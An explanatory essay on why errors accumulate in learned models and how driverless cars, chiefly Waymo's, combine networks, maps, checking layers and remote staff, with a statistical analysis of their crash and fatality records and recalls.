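The argument from accumulating errors begins with the same kind of conversion. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one step's result has no influence on another's. The chance of getting the first two right is p × p, and the chance of getting all of them right is

P(success) = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and 5,000 steps less than 1 percent of the time.

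Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned this into an argument against language models as such. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) let e be the chance that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated the claim in September 2025.

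The same formula can support the opposite mood. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved it for the length of task H that a model completes with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. With the same success rate, it can complete 693 steps at 99.9 percent accuracy per step and about 6,900 at 99.99 percent. Each gain in accuracy is less than one percentage point and would look trivial in an ordinary test, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

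The result also changes sharply if something catches errors. Let c be the share of errors that the model, a test or a person notices and corrects before they do harm. Then

P(success) = (1 − (1 − c) × (1 − p))ⁿ

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.999, correcting 90 percent of its errors (c = 0.9) reduces the chance of an uncorrected error from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per step. The chance of success over 1,000 steps rises from 37 percent to about 90 percent, although the model itself is no better.

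### Drift in models that copy people

A model that learned by imitation can do worse than pⁿ, because one error makes the next more likely. The NVIDIA team had to guard against this in its steering network. After a bad command, the camera shows a view unlike those in the training data, and the network's next command is likely to be worse.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how badly errors can accumulate. Let T be the number of steps and ε the model's chance of an error in the situations that the human demonstrator met. If errors had no after-effects, we would expect Tε of them. In the worst case, the first error puts the model in unfamiliar situations where it gets every remaining step wrong. An error at the start then leads to T mistakes, an error halfway leads to about T/2, and adding these up, weighted by the chance of each, gives about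 T²ε/2. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 50 expected mistakes instead of 0.1. Doubling the length of a drive can roughly quadruple the expected mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proved that the expected total never exceeds T²ε, and that for some tasks it does grow with the square of T.

More recordings of good driving don't necessarily improve a program that learns by imitating them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a person, on a track that floats in space. Training on extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, a program trained the same way kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied always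 jumped from some distance away, so the program had never seen what to do when it was right against one.

Their remedy, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner make its own mistakes:

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model drive, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Have the expert say what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the model and repeat.

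When the kart drifts towards the edge of the track, the next round of training includes how the expert would steer back. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

With this method, the expected extra cost is about uTε, where ε measures errors in the situations the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². If a single wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow in proportion to T².

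Bagnell (2015) concludes in *An Invitation to Imitation* that nobody learns to drive just by watching, because a learner has to try it and have somebody correct the mistakes. He also describes a failure that such corrections did not fix. A small drone trained this way to fly through a forest would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. It had no memory, so it needed a different design as well as better examples. Letting a half-trained car make mistakes on public roads is also dangerous. NVIDIA's artificially shifted images were a simple substitute for real mistakes, and reinforcement learning in a simulator is a more thorough one.

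Later theory showed that a copying model's errors don't always grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that errors can grow only linearly, by copying alone, if the model is trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's actions, as language models are. Their proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the model can match the expert exactly, and that it uses the same parameters at every step. Real drivers break the first assumption, since two of them will treat the same gap in traffic differently. When the expert's behaviour varies, errors can again grow with the square of the task's length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues accept that copying is often unstable in practice.

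### Must learned models fail at long tasks?

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and lists its assumptions: that the chance of an error is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that a model can never recover from one. He proposes a way to test these assumptions but reports no results, although other work does.

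The error rate rises over the course of a task, at least in simpler models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of common five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn, the model was given a word and had to add its number to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, yet within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. If it had been 99 percent accurate on every turn, 86 percent of its runs would have been free of errors after 15 turns.

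To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation history. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the more it made at turn 100, and larger models were just as prone to this. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly may well continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. This resembles a driving model drifting out of its lane, and it makes errors accumulate faster than LeCun's formula implies.

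However, the effect vanished in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test, models had to add up as many numbers as possible in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. By the simple formula, those results correspond to about 99.99 and 99.95 percent accuracy per step. The task is artificial and these models have long since been replaced, but the results show that drift comes from particular training methods and that developers can remove it.

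Errors also depend on the situation. Suppose a model makes one error per 1,000 steps on average, and its tasks are 1,000 steps long. If an error is equally likely at every step, the model completes 37 percent of tasks perfectly. If all the errors fall in the one task in ten that involves something unfamiliar, it completes at least 90 percent perfectly. Clustering raises the share of tasks completed perfectly, but it is a problem for driverless cars. If one car in a fleet can't handle a situation, the others probably can't either, because they all run the same software.

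The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest of the three. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter points out that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning and then correct it. Miranda's alternative to LeCun's formula allows for such corrections. If a model goes off track with probability e at each step and gets back on track with probability r, then in the long run it is off track for a share e/(e + r) of the steps. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.1, that is about 1 percent, whether the task has 1,000 steps or a million.

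LeCun could answer that he defined e as the chance of leaving the set of correct answers, so a mistake that the model later corrects doesn't count. That definition is consistent, but it no longer supports his conclusion, because e is then the rate of mistakes that are never corrected. That rate may be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes, and developers can lower it further by adding checks.

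Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a fairly small model, which saw only what it needed for that move. They then sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

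pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each move has a 99 percent chance of being correct and there is no voting, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of a perfect solution is about 34 percent, and with a four-vote lead it is about 99 percent. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Most of the errors here were occasional slips, which rarely win a vote, but a model repeats an error that comes from a misleading cue. If a model correctly recommends driving to have new tyres fitted only 46 percent of the time, requiring a lead of four votes lowers that to about 34 percent. Meyerson and colleagues also knew each step exactly in advance, but nobody can divide the work on the florist's website into a million small questions that each have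 one right answer.

Less tidy projects have succeeded too. If each of the 100,000 lines in the compiler that Carlini's agents wrote had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of a flawless program would have been less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. The compiler surely had flaws, but it still built the core of Linux because many errors are harmless and tests caught many of the others. The formula would also rule out long human projects, since people make mistakes at every stage, but people finish them by going back over their work.

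Learned models therefore fail at long tasks when an error goes unnoticed until it is too late to undo, not simply because the tasks are long. A car that has drifted half a metre can steer back because it gets a new picture of the lane many times a second, but it can't undo a collision. An agent building the florist's site will get an error message if the payment system breaks. But if it wrongly assumes that she delivers on Sundays, no message will appear, and it will build the calendar, the confirmation emails and the driver's schedule around that mistake.

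## How driverless cars combine learned models with other safeguards

A collision can't be undone, so companies that run driverless taxis don't rely on one network being right. A Waymo car has several learned models, three kinds of sensor, a detailed map and software that checks each planned path, and it can also send a question to a person. What the car's success shows about learned models depends on which of these parts does the driving. Waymo described the design in a December 2025 post and explained its reasons for much of it in an August 2026 post. Both posts are Waymo's account of its own product, and neither gives an error rate for any single part.

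### From sensor data to a planned path

Cameras capture the text on signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light, so a pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has bounced off something 30 metres away. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust that would block a camera's view.

A network that Waymo calls the sensor fusion encoder combines these readings over time. It outputs a list of objects and their properties, such as a cyclist 12 metres ahead. It also outputs embeddings, which are long rows of numbers that people can't interpret but that can encode details missing from the list. For example, a cyclist who glances over her shoulder may be about to change lanes, but the list may have no entry for glances.

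A slower network helps with unusual scenes. It is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then further on driving data. It can draw on general knowledge that driving logs lack, which is useful when a police officer is directing traffic by hand at a crash. According to Waymo, such models are too slow to control a car in real time and too weak at judging space to drive by themselves. At 30 miles an hour a car covers 13 metres every second, so the fast network has to keep it safe until the slow one produces a result.

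Both networks feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. In training, an error in the final path can change the parameters of all these networks, including those that process sensor data. Waymo's system is therefore trained end to end, but it isn't a pure end-to-end system because it also has to output explicit objects and road features that other software can inspect.

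The best versions of these models are too big to run in a car. Waymo trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce what the teacher does, a technique known as distillation. Distillation can give a student more information than a recording would. If a cyclist went straight on at a junction, the recording shows only that. A good teacher might put the chance of going straight at 70 percent and of turning left at 30 percent, and a student trained on both numbers will learn that a left turn was also possible.

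### The map and the checking layer

Waymo also gives the car a high-definition map, which it describes as a "prior". In probability theory, a prior is what you believe before you look:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

Suppose a car approaches a junction in heavy rain, and its camera picks up a blur that is twice as likely to appear if there is a stop sign as if there isn't. If one junction in 20 has a stop sign, the blur raises the odds of a sign from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 10 percent. But if the car's map shows a sign there, and the map is right 99 percent of the time, the blur raises the odds from 99:1 to 198:1, and the car should stop.

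Maps go out of date. If road workers have removed the sign and the camera has a clear view of the empty kerb, that view might be 1,000 times more likely without a sign than with one. The probability of a sign then drops to 9 percent. Waymo's networks don't have to calculate this explicitly, but they have to learn a similar balance between the map and the sensors, because both are inputs.

Before the car follows a path, a separate layer checks it against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks it if it breaks one or risks a collision. How much this helps depends on whether the checker and the driving model fail in the same situations. Let a be the rate of dangerous proposals, m the share that the checker misses, and s the share that it has no chance of catching because both parts rely on the same faulty information:

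rate of dangerous paths that get through = a × (s + (1 − s) × m)

Suppose a car's main model proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles, and a checker misses 1 percent of these paths. If the two share no faults, a dangerous path gets through once every 10 million miles. If a tenth of the dangerous proposals happen because the perception network failed to detect something, and the checker uses the same list of objects, one gets through about every 900,000 miles. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. Waymo calls its checking layer "independent", but it wrote in an earlier post that the explicit objects in its main model make the checks possible, so the two parts appear to share at least some information. The checker is also partly a learned model.

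### A burning vehicle beside a clear lane

Waymo describes only the danger and the outcome in its example of a burning vehicle with a clear lane beside it, but the system's design suggests the steps in between.

Lidar and radar detect a stationary vehicle and an empty lane, and the sensor fusion encoder passes on both. From this alone, the World Decoder could reasonably generate a path through the empty lane, and the checking layer might well approve it, since the path hits nothing and breaks no traffic law. But the camera images also go to the vision-language model, whose general training included a great deal about fires. Its output signals to the rest of the system that the scene is dangerous, and the decoder generates a path that turns around or takes another street. The checking layer also checks the new path, because a car that turns around can hit oncoming traffic.

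A fixed rule protects against dangers that an engineer anticipated. If nobody wrote a rule about fires, the vision-language model is the only part of the car that can keep it away from this one. So the safeguard for unanticipated situations is another learned model, which may fail in the ways that learned models do. Waymo uses the example to show what the model can do but gives no success rate for similar scenes.

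### Practice in simulation

Companies can't use public roads to train a car to avoid burning vehicles, so they do much of the training in simulation. The simplest kind, which engineers call open-loop simulation, replays a recording. Suppose a driver cut across three lanes in front of a Waymo car, and the company wants to know whether the car should have braked harder. In the replay the car brakes harder, but the van behind it follows its recorded path and hits it. The replay can't show what a real van driver would have done.

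In a closed-loop simulation the van brakes too, because a model controls it in response to what the car does. This can help with the drift that affects models trained by imitation, since a car that makes a small error has to deal with the consequences and can learn to recover, as the kart did. Waymo's simulator can also take a real scene, change the weather or time of day in response to a text prompt, and generate the camera and lidar data that the car would have received.

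A second system, the Critic, scores the driving on criteria ranging from obeying the law to braking comfortably. Together the simulator and the Critic provide the reinforcement learning described earlier. The Critic also reviews records of real trips and flags poor driving. Waymo generates a better alternative for each flagged event, retrains the driving model on these alternatives and tests the result in simulation. Waymo installs the new version in its cars only after a safety review that includes human experts.

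Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". That risk remains because Waymo builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model predicts that other drivers will be more considerate than they are, the simulated drivers will be too considerate, the car will learn to pull out into gaps that are too small, and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Waymo would then need driving on real roads to correct the error, which is a good argument for its view that no amount of simulation replaces driverless miles.

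Feedback from riders and communities helps for the same reason. Austin's school district kept reporting Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in November into whether the company's software fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

### What remote staff can and can't do

When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can ask a remote assistance agent for help. Tangermann (2026) explains in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that the agent watches live video from the car's exterior cameras and may recommend a lane or a path. Other requests are routine, such as checking whether someone has left the back seat dirty. Agents also help after crashes. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an agent who called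 911 after a Waymo car hit a pedestrian and later directed the car to the kerb.

Remote agents are too far away to prevent a collision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 2 to 3.5 metres in that time, and the agent still has to understand the scene and reply.

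Companies differ on whether staff may ever drive the car remotely. In early 2026, seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, writes that nobody can drive Aurora's trucks remotely, and that a truck that gets no answer from staff will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter mentions a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's staff may take direct control as a last resort and drive at up to 10 miles an hour. Seven weeks before Tesla answered, its vice president of vehicle engineering told senators that the driving controls "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he was talking only about hackers.

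All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen substantially and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers, but it withheld the figures as confidential.

Waymo's staffing limits how much remote help its cars can get. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents worked roughly 11,800 hours a week, while the cars covered over 4 million miles. Even if the agents were always busy, that comes to less than 11 seconds of human attention per mile. Waymo can't be driving its cars by remote control with so few people, but the agents would have time to answer a short question every few miles.

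The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the state's new rules require companies to report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it. Companies don't have to report a car that gets stuck, receives advice and carries on by itself, so the reports won't cover every case in which a car needs help.

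Remote agents can give a driverless car wrong advice. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

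Markey's office takes this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is fair, but it applies more to agents' answers to factual questions than to the paths they suggest. The car can check whether a cyclist is in a suggested path, but it has much less to check a factual answer against, because it sent the question when its own evidence left some doubt. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped, but a person's advice led it to reverse that decision.

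Remote help also runs short when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some of them requested confirmation first. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that requests far exceeded normal levels from about 5 p.m., so answers slowed and some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service within an hour.

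Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. But emergency dispatchers had to call Waymo 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

A team of 70 can support thousands of cars only if the cars have problems at different times. In a citywide blackout, many have problems at once. Waymo has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. That should help in another blackout, but perhaps not if something else stops the whole fleet.

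### Could one network be enough?

Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies betting on end-to-end networks, which they say can reason about the road as people do. One argument for this approach is that when engineers decide what one part of a system should pass to the next, they may leave out something that matters, such as a cyclist's glance. A single network can learn what to keep, and engineers have fewer hand-written rules to maintain.

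Waymo accepts much of this. It says its old collection of specialised models became unmaintainable as the service grew, and that data, rather than "brittle human priors", should determine what is relevant. The field has been moving in this direction for a decade, and it is reasonable to ask why the trend should stop where Waymo has.

Tesla's supporters also argue that if its network learns to drive in general, and not just on particular mapped streets, the company could expand very quickly and overtake Waymo. Electrek sees no clear evidence that this is happening. It cites a figure, confirmed in July 2026, of 380,000 miles driven by Teslas without supervision, which is less than Waymo's fleet covers in a day.

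Those miles show that an end-to-end system using only cameras can carry passengers with nobody supervising from inside the car, which many engineers once doubted. But they are too few to show that it does so safely enough. By the calculation in the previous section, even a perfect record over 380,000 miles would only let us say with 95 percent confidence that serious failures happen less than once in about 127,000 miles. The miles also don't test one network working alone, since Tesla's remote staff can step in and drive.

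The case against pure end-to-end systems comes mostly from Waymo, which competes with companies developing them. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried them and found them "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He didn't say what the bar is, which systems Waymo had tested or how far short they fell.

The words "at the scale that we operate" may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a system makes one fatal error every 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have such an error every two and a half weeks, and no company could keep operating with that record. A fleet that has driven 380,000 miles in total would have had only a 4 percent chance of encountering the problem. Tesla's engineers could therefore honestly report that their system works even if Waymo's engineers would find the same system unacceptable.

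Waymo also objects that a pure end-to-end network is a black box, because it is hard to work out why it chose a particular steering command. This is true, but a list of objects doesn't explain why the World Decoder chose a particular path either. The list does make it possible to check for specific errors, such as a path that runs through a pedestrian on the list. A rival could train its network to produce a similar list and add a checker, which would make the two designs hard to tell apart.

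The argument is also hard to settle from results on the road, because the companies differ in several ways at once. Tesla's cars have no lidar, for instance. Thirumalai says that visibility in Waymo's training was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed. That is a reason to fit more sensors, but an end-to-end network could use them just as well. If Tesla's cars do worse than Waymo's, the cause might be the missing lidar, the lack of a detailed map, the single network or less experience. A fair test would use the same sensors, training data and roads, and remove only the explicit objects and the checking layer. Waymo could publish such a comparison.

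### Do the safeguards count against learned models?

Waymo reports 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles. That figure measures the whole system, including the map, the rules and the people on call, in places the company chose. Nobody outside the company can say how much worse the learned models would do without those supports. A critic can therefore argue, with some justification, that the models can't cope by themselves and that the safety record is a credit to the engineers who added the supports.

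Human drivers also rely on supports such as maps, painted lanes and traffic lights, and that doesn't mean they can't drive. Most of Waymo's supports, including the simulator, the Critic and the checking layer, are themselves wholly or partly learned models. Maps and traffic rules also can't show that the cyclist ahead is about to swerve. Predicting such things is the open-ended part of ordinary driving, and the learned models do it many times a second without help.

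Of all the safeguards, human help casts the most doubt on the models' ability to handle new situations, because it is requested when the software's confidence is low. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, remote staff can be attending to them for at most 6 percent of their driving time, so the models handle at least 94 percent without human help. A system that only recalled or blended old examples could not plausibly do that in city traffic. The remaining few percent might be trivial questions about dirty seats, or might include most of the situations that are really new.

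We could judge whether the models have learned something general about driving by measuring how often an agent's answer changes what the car does, especially in the first months in a new city. A rate that starts low in each new city would mean they have, while one that starts high every time and falls only as engineers add local fixes would mean people are still supplying much of the understanding.

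## How well driverless cars drive

For a driverless car, driving well can mean crashing less often than human drivers on the streets it serves, handling unusual situations sensibly, or being able to drive wherever a person could. Waymo's crash record is very good, but its cars do much worse in unusual situations, and no company's cars can drive everywhere a person could. Nearly all the evidence comes from Waymo, because other companies don't publish how far their cars have driven without a human driver.

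### Crashes per mile

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Over that distance its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average drivers would have had in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. From these figures we can work out the counts. If average drivers would have had b crashes, Waymo's cars had b − 55. The unrounded reduction is 94.8 percent, so

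b = 55 / 0.948 ≈ 58

Waymo's cars therefore had about 3 serious crashes, and average drivers would have had about 58. Chance has a large effect on such a small count, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent. But if the cars were no safer than average drivers, the probability of 3 or fewer serious crashes would be less than one in a billion billion.

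The comparison then depends on whether 58 is the right number. Waymo's researchers start from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and adjust for where in each county the cars drive. For example, suppose human drivers crash once per million miles in the suburbs and six times per million downtown, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their overall rate is 2 crashes per million miles. If a taxi fleet does 60 percent of its driving downtown, its human benchmark is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4 crashes per million miles.

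Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one crashed Waymo. The researchers therefore count crashed vehicles for both Waymo and human drivers. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 would make its cars look much worse than they are.

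People also fail to report many crashes to the police. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32 percent that go unreported. Its cars' rate is 82 percent below the corrected human rate and about 74 percent below the uncorrected one. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for serious injuries, so the figure of 58 may be slightly too low.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has independently checked Waymo's safety record. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower,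 almost the same reduction that Waymo reported.

| | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human benchmark | Waymo: difference | IIHS: difference, all police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied |

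Waymo's own rate doesn't vary much between cities, but the highest human benchmark is more than three times the lowest, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. IIHS had little data for Austin. It also included crashes without injuries and covered earlier years, so its results needn't match Waymo's, but the wide gap in San Francisco suggests that the choice of method matters a great deal there. Even if Waymo had used Phoenix's benchmark, the lowest of the five, for every city, its cars would still have had about 66 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

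### Objections to the crash figures

Waymo accepts that part of the benefit comes from its robotaxis often travelling empty between passengers, when there is nobody inside to be injured. But its figures also include injuries to pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 percent below the benchmark, so empty cars can't explain much of the difference.

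Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, 48 percent fewer than the roughly 169 human drivers would have had over the same distance. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of about 183), compared with a sixth in the human benchmark, mainly because the reductions in other kinds were larger, reaching 96 percent for collisions at intersections. The high share therefore doesn't show that the cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them. Still, odd braking may well have caused some of the 88 crashes, and Waymo doesn't say who was at fault.

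Waymo also does the analysis itself and has a lot to gain from a good result. But federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury, it publishes the data behind its figures, and its methods have passed peer review. IIHS reached a similar result for injuries, though it too had to rely on the mileage that Waymo volunteers. Waymo doesn't classify a crash as serious until it has the police report, and the counts are so small that a few late reports could change the result, though three more serious crashes would still leave the reduction at about 90 percent.

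A more important limitation is that "average drivers" include people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The data show that its cars are safer than the current mix of drivers, but not whether they are safer than a careful driver.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

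Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The calculation used earlier for failures, which statisticians call the rule of three, also works for deaths: after m miles without one, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/m. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show that it was below that rate, a fleet would need

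3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, but at least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed somebody in another vehicle. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a second driver then hit the rider and fled. Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but the human figures include blameless drivers too, so both have to count.

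At the national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Two deaths is too close to that to show whether driverless cars are safer or more dangerous than average. If those two were the only deaths, the 95 percent upper limit would be about 2.3 per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be twice the national one. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

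Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a higher figure in late 2024. He said in ABC15's *What happens when a Waymo gets confused?* that we may not know whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers until they have driven a billion miles. We already have enough data to judge injuries, but his estimate is reasonable for deaths. Average drivers would have about 11 deaths over a billion miles. A fleet that was no safer would have five or fewer only 4 percent of the time, so a count that low would be good evidence of a safer fleet. But even a fleet that halved the risk would have only about an even chance of five or fewer deaths. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need another three and a half years to reach a billion.

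For now, there is some indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is Waymo's own and has the weaknesses described in the previous section. The fall in serious injuries is better evidence, because many of the kinds of crash that seriously injure people also kill people. For deaths to rise while serious injuries fell by 95 percent, the cars would have to fail in some way that is rare but usually fatal.

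### Unusual situations

More than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a reprint of a New York Times article, Waymo had prepared by restricting where people could order a car, sending an employee to the city's emergency centre and keeping a team ready to drive stuck cars by hand. Its cars still started stalling more than two hours before the show. They blocked intersections, several ran out of battery power, and tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic to remove the stalled cars. Some drivers were stuck behind them for over three hours. At least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. A passenger in the other had watched a man put a firework on the road and light it before the car drove over it.

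Little of this would show up in crash statistics. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that big crowds are normal in a city, so what the industry calls an edge case may be unusual only for driverless cars.

More detail is available about safety defects, because companies have to describe them in recall reports to NHTSA. A software recall usually means updating the software or restricting where the cars drive. In its reports, Waymo explains what went wrong and what it changed, though this is the company's own account.

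NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus violations by Waymo's cars to a software update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations. By 17 November it had updated every car to prioritize staying stopped.

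*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and rejected a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. But most of the incidents now under review at NHTSA happened after the update, according to Coglianese (2026) in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. One was the January case in Austin, in which a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer. The NTSB lists another incident, two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The agent's error was unrelated to the defect Waymo had repaired, so the same dangerous behaviour had at least two causes. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging,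 although schools were closed for part of the period.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away. The car had detected the danger but responded wrongly, much like the language models that recommended walking to the car wash despite having the information that the car had to be there.

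Waymo's first remedy did not change this behaviour, but used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely, while engineers worked on a permanent fix. According to SFist (2026), Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas two weeks after the recall because of extreme weather and further trouble with flooded areas.

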